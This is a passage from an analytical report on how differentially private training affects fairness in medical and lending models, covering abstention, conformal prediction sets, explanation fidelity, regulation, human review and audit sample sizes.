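Rabanser and colleagues provide better evidence from tests in which they made one class rare. Non-private models had lower confidence scores on the rare class, but their correct answers for it still scored higher than their wrong ones. With strong privacy and a very rare class, this order often reversed, so the first rare cases the model answered were ones it got wrong. Temperature scaling could not fix this in a two-class model, because it lowers all confidence scores without changing their order.

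### How abstention can widen a gap

The tests with rare classes did not involve demographic groups. The main evidence on how abstention affects groups comes from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which used models trained without differential privacy. On all five datasets, abstention raised average accuracy but helped the worst-off group less than others, and sometimes lowered that group's accuracy.

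In one dataset, the model had to detect fluid around a lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. As the model abstained more, accuracy for the worst-off group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a test on pairs of sentences, having the model answer only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

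Jones and colleagues explain this with a margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

| Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on answered cases | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 62% |
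| 60% | 68% | 33% |
| 40% | 32% | 33% |

For symmetric curves of this general kind, abstention provably raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Private training can push a rare group below 50%, as it did with the rare digit in the gradient-direction experiments, and a high confidence score could then be a sign of error for that group.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they trained the model to minimise loss on the worst-off group. That training needs group labels, and under DP-SGD it would have the same limits as other methods that give a small group more weight.

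### Who bears the uncertainty

In the bell-curve example, the model refers 38% of the 90% group and 67% of the 60% group to a person. If these were loan applicants, the second group would wait for manual review more often, and some might lose a house or a car while they wait. Prediction sets have much the same effect in lending. When the only labels are "repay" and "default", a set containing both rules out neither, so a person has to decide.

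In medicine, a larger prediction set can mean more tests. If it contains both viral and bacterial pneumonia, for example, the doctor still has to find out whether antibiotics would help. More testing can be better than a confident wrong diagnosis, but it means delay and worry for the patient, and sometimes radiation from another scan. How much referral helps also depends on how well the reviewers do their work.

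In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how prediction sets affect human decisions. They recruited 600 people online for three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph, naming it from a short biography, and recognising an emotion in a voice. Some participants worked alone, and others saw sets with about 90% coverage. The models were again not private.

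The researchers compared how much the sets helped participants judge different groups, such as younger and older people in the photographs. For each group, they divided the odds of a correct answer with sets by the odds without them. The table shows the ratio between the most-helped and least-helped groups, where 1 means equal help.

| Task | One threshold for everyone | Equal coverage for each group |
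|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by sex | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by sex | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made prediction sets less equally helpful across groups in all three tasks. Raising coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate requires larger sets, which help people less. In the photograph task, the largest difference in coverage between age groups fell from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but the largest difference in average set size grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16. For photographs of older people, the sets went from helping slightly to hindering slightly, although neither effect was statistically significant.

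The ratios can't fall below 1, so chance alone would push them up. The participants also were not doctors or loan officers. Even so, the same pattern in three tasks is a good reason not to treat equal coverage as proof of fairness. The concern is probably greater for models trained with differential privacy, because a group that loses more accuracy to privacy will need larger sets to reach 90% coverage.

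Cresswell and colleagues recommend making set sizes equal instead, but their results only partly support this. In the biography task, a different kind of prediction set had almost the same average size for men and women, yet the ratio was 1.34, about as high as with equal coverage. Equal sizes can also hide missed diagnoses, since a hospital could shrink a minority group's sets by leaving out the right answer more often.

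## Whether explanations reveal or repair the harm

An explanation of a poor prediction could help a doctor or loan applicant spot a mistake that the confidence score did not reveal. But explanations usually list the inputs that affected the prediction, while private training causes harm earlier, when the model learns how much weight to give each input. An explanation can therefore be accurate without showing that privacy caused the mistake. Test results for each group would reveal more, at least to a hospital or regulator deciding whether to accept a model.

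### What "explanation" can mean

People use the word for at least three different things.

| Explanation | Invented example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | "Credit history too short" | Which inputs lowered this person's score |
| Description of the model's limits | "Detects 88% of cases in patients under 70 and 79% in older patients" | A gap between groups, but not its cause |
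| Account of the training | "DP-SGD, ε = 3 for each patient" | A possible cause, but not the size of any loss |

To find out how much differential privacy harmed a group, a reader would need the group's results, the training details and the results of a comparable non-private model.

Software can also explain a decision by identifying the training records that influenced it most. This might show directly that the model had seen few people like the applicant. However, *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out that private training conflicts with tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues estimated how whole groups of patients influenced a private model, but they had to consult the patients' records, so the model's privacy guarantee would not cover publishing such estimates.

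### Legal requirements

Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses a completed application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. This duty still applies after the 2026 rule that removed the effects test. But the lender doesn't have to disclose how it trained its model, or how accurate the model is for people like the applicant.

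The EU's GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested the company could do this by describing how different data would have changed the result.

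Besides requiring testing and human oversight, the AI Act gives people a right, under Article 86, to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain significant decisions, including those based on credit scoring. This right does not generally cover medical devices. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisation using it instructions that include the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

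As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would delay the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to no later than 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The proposal did not list Article 86 for delay, although the right in that article depends on the high-risk categories. Lenders and device makers can confirm the current dates in the latest consolidated text.

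US rules on clinical software depend on the product. Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified health-record software to give users details of the predictive tools they supply, including how the developers tested them for validity and fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements, so they may no longer apply. A separate law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

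None of these rules requires anyone to state ε.

### A refusal with accurate reasons

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. Its model adds up a score $s$ and converts it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so the cutoff is a score of about 2.2. One applicant has a short credit history and an irregular income, but has paid rent on time for two years. Few borrowers in the training data have a rent record, so the private model has learned only a little about how rent payments relate to loan repayment.

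| | Non-private model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant's score | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Short credit history | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Irregular income | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| High card balance | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Rent paid on time | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Total score | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Estimated chance of repaying | 92% | 80% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The private model refuses the loan, and the lender's notice lists three reasons: credit history, income and card balance. All three are correct because each lowered the score, but each lowered it by the same amount in the model that approves the loan. The decision changed because the private model gave too little weight to the rent record. Since the rent record still raised the score, it doesn't belong on a list of reasons for refusal.

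Advice on how to get approved would also be accurate but unfair. The applicant needs another 0.8 points. Building up an average credit history would add only 0.7, so the applicant would also have to reduce the card balance. The non-private model would have approved the applicant without either change. Ferry and colleagues cite research showing that following this kind of advice can take more effort for some groups than for others, though for reasons other than private training.

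The reasons a lender gives can sometimes expose the problem. If noise had made the rent record count against the applicant, the notice might list "rent paid on time" as a reason, and anyone could see that something was wrong. A lender that compared the two columns of the table would also find the cause at once, but the applicant sees only part of one column.

"Limited credit experience," a standard reason for refusal, is still misleading, though it sounds closer to the truth. It suggests that the applicant's file lacks information, but in this case the model has not learned how to use the information in the file.

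### Explanations of private models

The contributions in the example are exact because the model simply adds them up. A neural network is more complicated, so separate software has to estimate how much each input mattered. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the model does.

Private training seems to make explanations less faithful to the model. In *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) trained seven types of network on 11 sets of images and time series, with and without differential privacy, and applied nine explanation methods. One test hid parts of each image in order of the importance the explanation gave them. If an explanation is faithful, hiding the most important parts first should reduce the model's confidence much faster than hiding the least important first. Explanations of models trained with DP-SGD almost always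 ranked last on this test. In artificial images where only the shapes near the centre mattered, the private models' heatmaps spread into irrelevant areas.

Some of these heatmaps may accurately reflect worse models. If a private model bases its answer on irrelevant areas, a good heatmap should highlight them. On skin photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 86% to 71% at $\varepsilon=4.66$. On one time-series dataset, two different private networks both scored exactly 89.21%, which suggests that each gave the same answer for every input, leaving no differences between predictions to explain.

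Cresswell describes the study as finding severe deterioration, but the study mostly reports rankings, which don't show how far fidelity fell. There were also exceptions to the deterioration. In one test of whether tiny changes to an image alter its explanation, private versions of one network did best on three of the four types of image.

Saifullah and colleagues recommend combining differential privacy with federated learning, which made the explanations less noisy. But the combined method often had a looser privacy budget. On the artificial images, one network had $\varepsilon=60$ with federated learning and $\varepsilon=4.6$ without it, so weaker privacy may account for some of the improvement. They also recommend explanation methods that work by altering the input, because these produced less noisy heatmaps than other methods did on privately trained models. They acknowledge that a clear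 heatmap is worthless if it doesn't reflect what the model does.

*Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) found a milder effect in decision trees. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, a very strict privacy budget, the ranking of the most important inputs changed, but inputs still affected predictions in mostly the same way. A change in ranking could still matter to a refused borrower, because a credit notice lists only the top few reasons.

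### Worse explanations for some groups

Fidelity can also differ between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied methods that explain a model by building a simpler one that approximates it. They measured fidelity as the share of cases where the two models agree. The table gives results, in percentage points, for neural networks trained without differential privacy and explained with LIME, which builds a separate simple model around each case.

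| Outcome and groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Income, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Re-offending, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The minority did not always get the worst explanations. The income figures come from the Adult dataset, where about two thirds of the people are men. The gap between men and women was 20.6 points, so if women had been worse off, they would have been about 14 points below the average. The worse-off group was only 6.9 points below it, which implies that the explanations were worse for men.

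The gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, at 2.4 points or less on both measures. SHAP, another popular method, had no gap when it used every input but did when it used fewer. This is a concern for credit notices, which also leave out most inputs.

Unequal fidelity can hide discrimination from an auditor. Let $B$ be the original model's yes-or-no decision, $E$ its imitation's, and "gap" the difference in approval rates between groups 1 and 0. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

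$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=\mathbb E[E-B\mid\text{group }1]-\mathbb E[E-B\mid\text{group }0].$$

Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, while its imitation approves 66% of men and 60% of women. An auditor who studied only the imitation would find a gap of 6 points instead of 20.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues tested six explanation methods on several measures, including fidelity and stability. Quality differed significantly between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about eight. Overall, differences in fidelity were more common for neural networks. But in the one lending dataset, on German loan applicants, fidelity differed significantly between the sexes for five of the six methods with logistic regression and for none with a neural network.

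In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used simulations to find out why such gaps arise. The gaps grew when the relationship between inputs and outcome varied by group, when the training data left out part of a group's range, and when the model lacked an important input. The first condition probably also worsens the harm from private training, so the same people could get both worse predictions and worse explanations.

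No study has compared the fidelity of private models' explanations across demographic groups. Saifullah and colleagues did not compare groups, and the studies of group fidelity did not use private models. Heavy noise could make a model easier to explain. When Balagopalan and colleagues removed every input related to race from the bar-exam data, their models gave everyone the same answer, which reduced the fidelity gap to zero but made the explanations useless.

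### Privacy risks from explanations

Explanations can also leak private information. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, identify its training records or reconstruct someone's private data. The researchers found no type of explanation that was always unsafe and no defence that always worked.

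In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), an attack that used SHAP explanations correctly identified whether a record was in the training data 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker might have achieved some of that improvement over guessing from the predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each attack with a version that doesn't use explanations.

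According to Ferry and colleagues, explanations are more likely to expose unusual members of minority groups. Differential privacy helps protect these people if they are in the training data. Its guarantee holds as long as the software that explains decisions doesn't use the training records again, for example to show the applicant a similar past customer.

The differential privacy guarantee doesn't protect the new applicant, because the explanation depends on the applicant's own record. Some of the attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed reconstruct a person's details from a shared or stolen explanation. Adding noise to the explanation would give some protection, but Cresswell points out that the explanation would then change each time the software produced it. A borrower who asked twice might get different reasons for the same refusal.

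### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best direct test of whether explanations help people resist a bad model. The researchers gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations with the predictions.

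| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a useful benefit remains possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 69% accurate, which is worse than with no AI.

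The explanations clearly showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A private model's explanation may give no such sign of a mistake, because its heatmap could highlight the right part of the lung even if the model had learned too little about what a rare disease looks like there. Explanations would then probably help even less, although Jabbour and colleagues did not test private models.

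Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

### Publishing ε and results by group

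The case for explaining the model as a whole is better. A hospital that knows a model misses more disease in older patients can limit the model's use or choose another product, without relying on doctors to spot each mistake. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking how a tool performs in subgroups before trusting it. A regulator could also use subgroup results to compare products.

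Buyers need both the privacy budget, ε, and the results by group, because they can't infer either from the other. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained private X-ray models from different starting weights, and performance varied widely at similar privacy budgets. A hospital that knew only ε could not have told a good model from a poor one.

A developer that publishes ε should also publish δ and state whether the guarantee covers each patient or only each record, and whether ε includes the privacy loss from choosing settings. It should also disclose whether it pretrained the model on other patients' records without differential privacy.

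Cresswell argues that ε and δ are too technical for many of the people who need to use them, and urges researchers to translate them into plain language. One option is to publish an upper limit, like the one Gomez and colleagues calculated, on the share of people in the training data whom an attacker could identify.

Results by group should come with the number of people tested and the results of a comparable non-private model. The developer can train that model without releasing it, though publishing its results would still reveal a little about the training records. Exact results for a tiny group carry a greater risk. If a hospital reported that its model had detected a rare disease in all three patients from one small community, it would reveal that three people there had the disease. Merging groups or adding noise would reduce this risk but make the results less informative.

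Group averages can still hide poor results for unusual patients. Under the AI Act, the instructions that include performance figures go to the hospital or lender that uses the system, so a refused borrower may never see them.

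## Whether human oversight can compensate

If a private model makes more mistakes for one group, a hospital or lender can have staff review individual predictions, or it can test the whole model and decide whether to use it. The evidence so far suggests that reviewers miss too many errors to close the gap between groups. Testing can find the gap, but it requires hundreds of cases from the affected group. Showing that privacy caused the gap also requires a non-private model to compare it with, which the hospital or lender may never see.

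### Requirements in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require both kinds of oversight, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Systems put on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit some of the duties for medical devices where existing product law protects people equally well.

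According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum and does not require equal accuracy across groups.

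Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, meaning the hospital or lender that uses the system, must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing rules on internal governance. The provider must run its own monitoring after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to give providers guidance on how to plan this, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

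Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard it would be to enforce the rule on automation bias. A regulator can check that the manual warns against over-reliance, but that is little evidence of how a tired radiologist behaves at the end of a shift. The GDPR already lets people ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions, including many loan refusals.

In the US, a rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids healthcare providers that receive federal funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through decision-support tools. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics. This duty is poorly suited to catching errors caused by private training, because an X-ray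 model whose only input is an image may have no such variable, even if clipping and noise have made it much worse for older patients.

The general ban still covers such a model, but enforcement is uncertain. The American College of Radiology observed that reorganisation and changing priorities at the health department, HHS, had made its plans less clear. The relevant part of the federal code was still in the eCFR, the government's online version, on 13 July 2026. Later that month HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the civil-rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. The Affordable Care Act is a separate law, but its ban on racial discrimination comes from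 Title VI, so a hospital accused of an unintended racial disparity probably has a stronger defence than before.

Hospitals may also learn less from the companies that supply their software. Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that HHS has finalised its plan to drop the required disclosures about predictive tools in health-record software, and expects that hospitals will have to audit these tools themselves. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in January 2025 draft guidance that makers report performance for relevant subgroups, but its guidance is not binding. The agency's more recent discussion paper, described by Reuter (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, concerns generative AI rather than models that classify scans.

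In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* for US banks, replacing a version from 2011. It recommends that banks have independent experts challenge a model, compare its predictions with real outcomes and, where useful, benchmark it against other models. The advice also covers models that banks buy, although sellers may withhold the code and data.

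The bank guidance leaves large gaps in protection for refused borrowers. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its main text does not call for results by group. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot show which refused applicants would have repaid. The guidance is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act on violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

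### How many errors reviewers must catch

Suppose a private model is wrong in 10% of majority cases and 20% of minority cases. If reviewers catch half of the errors in each group, the error rates fall to 5% and 10%, and a gap of 5 points remains. To bring the minority error rate down to 5%, they would have to catch 75% of the errors in minority cases.

Reviewers also overturn some predictions that were right. If the model's error rate for a group is $e$, and reviewers correct a share $c$ of its errors but spoil a share $f$ of its correct answers, the group's final error rate is

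$$e(1-c)+(1-e)f \;=\; f+e\,(1-c-f).$$

| | Majority errors per 1,000 | Minority errors per 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 200 | 10 points |
| Reviewers catch half | 50 | 100 | 5 points |
| Reviewers catch half but spoil 5% of correct answers | 95 | 140 | 4.5 points |
| Reviewers catch half for the majority and 75% for the minority | 50 | 50 | None |

If human reviewers wrongly overturn just one in twenty of the model's correct answers, the majority group loses nearly all the benefit of review, because the model gives far more correct answers than wrong ones.

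If reviewers are equally good at checking both groups, the formula implies that review multiplies the gap by $1-c-f$. The gap vanishes only when $c+f=1$. Reviewers are then wrong equally often whether the model was right or wrong, so they get no benefit from using it.

Reviewing only the minority's cases would be easier, since correcting half of the errors without introducing new ones would bring that group's error rate down to the majority's 10%. A hospital could do this for patients over 80, but a US lender generally could not select applications for review by race.

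Reviewers may do better than the model on cases where differential privacy makes it less accurate, because clipping and noise don't affect what a person already knows. In the earlier loan example, an officer could recognise the value of two years of rent payments even though the private model could not. I expect review to help less in diagnosis, where a disease too rare for the model to learn may also be one that the doctor has never seen.

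 Reviewers also need a reason to look twice, and a private model's confidence score may not give them one.

### How well reviewers do

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms, compared them with research on how people use such tools, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Such policies may even cause harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and gives the agency someone to blame. The survey covers governments, but a hospital that answers concerns about a differentially private model with "a doctor always checks" also assumes that people can oversee the model effectively.

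In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans and whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, with help from an algorithm's risk score. The scores made people's predictions more accurate. But however the researchers presented the scores, participants could not judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were, and did not rely on the algorithm less when it performed worse. They also showed bias in how they used the algorithm.

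The participants' failure to adjust to the algorithm's accuracy matters most here, because reviewers who need to catch 75% of the model's errors on one group and 50% on another must trust it less for the first group. Loan officers may do better than the participants, since they have training and see the results of some of their decisions.

Studies of doctors give mixed results. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all 44 had received 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. If the errors affected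 only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 23 points. The trial was small, but its result agrees with the larger vignette study described earlier, in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

Reviewers may also lose some of the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. When working without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or patients could explain part of the fall.

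The best result comes from Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without AI, and false alarms were equally common. An AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, so the programme put more human effort where cancer was most likely. The trial shows that people and AI can work well together, at least when the AI is good and someone has tested the whole procedure. It did not test whether radiologists could compensate for a model that had become worse for one group.

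None of these studies used a model trained with differential privacy. A hospital could run its own trial by giving reviewers past cases with known diagnoses and counting how many of the model's errors they correct in each group. If the model were wrong on 20% of 150 minority cases, reviewers would see about 30 errors. If they corrected 75% of those, the margin of error on that rate would be about 15 percentage points. With 900 cases, it would be about 6 points.

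### How many cases a test needs

Testing the whole model avoids relying on reviewers to notice each mistake. Suppose a non-private model is right about 85% of one group and a private model about 80%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If they test each model on a separate sample, the number of people from the group that they need for each model is

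$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl(0.85\times0.15+0.80\times0.20\bigr)}{0.05^2}\approx 900.$$

If a group makes up 5% of patients, a hospital needs records from 18,000 patients per model to find 900 members of the group. Measuring missed disease takes far more records, because only patients who have the disease count. If one in ten members of the group has it, and detection also drops from 85% to 80%, the hospital needs records from 180,000 patients per model. Smaller drops take many more cases to detect. A fall from 85% to 75% takes about 250 cases per model, while a fall from 85% to 83% takes about 5,300.

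Running both models on the same people reduces the sample needed to compare them, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their error counts. The sample size needed then depends on how often only one of the models is right.

| Share of cases where only one model is right | Cases needed from the group |
|---|---|
| 6% | 190 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 29% (the models' errors are unrelated) | 910 |

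Two models trained on the same records will often make the same mistakes, so a few hundred cases may be enough. Even in the last row, pairing halves the number of people needed, because both models are tested on the same 910.

Checking many groups requires larger samples. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing each group at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but if the models are tested on separate samples, it raises the required sample size from 900 to about 1,530 per model.

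Monitoring after deployment is a poor substitute for this comparison. Mohammadi and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean tracking performance over time, including drift in fairness between subgroups. But the harm from differential privacy occurs during training, before monitoring begins. If a model is right about 80% of older patients on its first day and 80% a year later, a system that checks for deterioration won't flag a problem.

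### A comparison model that the hospital can't see

Only the developer can supply the non-private model, because no one else has the records to train it. Giving that model to the hospital would expose the patients whom differential privacy was meant to protect. The developer may also not want to produce evidence that its product could have been better.

A hospital can test a private model without having a non-private version to compare it with. If the developer promises 85% accuracy for a group, about 430 of the hospital's own cases from that group are enough to detect that the true figure is 80%. This test can't show whether the shortfall came from privacy, different scanners or sicker patients. The hospital can also compare the private model with its doctors or with the tool it uses now. That comparison may matter more for deciding whether to adopt the model than a comparison with a non-private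 model, which would mainly show the developer whether to change the training.

EU law complicates a joint test. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets deployers as well as providers use specially protected data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias, though it doesn't require them to look for it. The ban on sharing the data with other parties still applies, so a hospital relying on this permission can't send patients' ethnicity to the developer. The developer can't safely send its non-private model to the hospital either.

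To get around this, the developer could run both models on the hospital's scans and return the predictions, which the hospital would match with its own ethnicity records. Sharing the scans would need a separate legal basis, since they are health data. The developer would also have to trust the hospital, because anyone who suspected that a patient was in the training data could add that patient's scan to the batch and study the non-private model's prediction.

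### What an audit can reveal

The model's $\varepsilon$ covers only its training data, so it doesn't protect the patients in an audit's test set. Adding noise to the audit's results protects them with little loss of accuracy if the audit reports only one result. Suppose the hospital runs the paired test on 310 people and counts how many more of them the non-private model got right. It expects a difference of about 16, with a sampling error of about 5.5. One person can change the count by at most 1, so at $\varepsilon=1$ the added noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4.

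As with recalibration, questions about overlapping groups have to share the privacy budget. With 20 questions, the noise in each answer is about 28, more than the difference the hospital is looking for. A thorough private audit therefore needs data on many more people, a looser budget or a short list of questions chosen in advance.

That noise does not protect the patients whose records trained the non-private model. One training record could in principle change any number of that model's predictions, so a small amount of noise gives no formal guarantee. A single accuracy figure for 310 people probably reveals very little in practice, but the developer should not describe the published comparison as differentially private.

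Cresswell points out that collecting and storing group labels for fairness checks exposes people to ordinary leaks and hacking. The added risk is small for a hospital that already records ethnicity, but larger for a lender that has to start collecting it.

An auditor may also want to check the privacy claim. If an attack on the model succeeds more often than the stated $\varepsilon$ allows, the claim is false. An attack that stays within that limit doesn't prove the claim because, as Cresswell notes, a stronger attack might always exist. Confirming $\varepsilon$ requires access to the training code and settings, so the hospital has to rely on the developer or on an auditor the developer lets in.

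### Refusing, retraining or using another pathway

An organisation that finds a gap in accuracy between groups can refuse to deploy the model, which a reviewer with one case cannot do. Green argues that governments should start from refusal, and that an agency should adopt an algorithm only after showing that it is appropriate and that any proposed human oversight works. But refusal can also harm people if the current service is worse. A differentially private model that is right for 80% of minority patients may still be an improvement for them over a clinic that is right for 75%, even if the majority gains more.

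Only whoever trains the model can change $\varepsilon$. Raising it often recovers some accuracy but weakens the protection of people in the training data. Models already released also count toward the total. If a hospital releases a model at $\varepsilon=1$ and then another at $\varepsilon=3$, trained on the same patients, the total is $\varepsilon=4$.

The law can discourage providers from retraining a model to fix a known gap in error rates between groups. In the US, a medical device maker that retrains its model may need a new FDA review unless the agency has already authorised a plan for such changes. In the EU, retraining could count as a significant design change and bring an older, exempt system under the AI Act.

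The hospital can instead send the affected group to another pathway, such as doctors working without the model. In the example where the model is wrong on 10% of majority cases and 20% of minority cases, suppose doctors alone are wrong on about 12% of minority cases. Sending the whole minority group to them narrows the gap between the groups to about 2 points. When reviewers checked the model, catching half its errors and spoiling 5% of its correct answers, the minority's error rate was 14%. The separate pathway is better here, but it takes more of the doctors' time, and the group may wait longer for a diagnosis.

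Human oversight can compensate only if staff can recognise the group before the model makes a prediction. Age is easy to recognise, but a patient with a rare form of a common disease looks like everyone else until diagnosed. Cresswell cites evidence that leaving a group's records out of training to protect its privacy only shifts the vulnerability to another group, so this is not a good alternative.

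A lender that can't sort applicants by race could instead send everyone with a short credit history and a long rent record to a loan officer, and check later whether those applicants repaid. The loan officer would need the authority to approve applicants against the model's advice and enough time to read their files.
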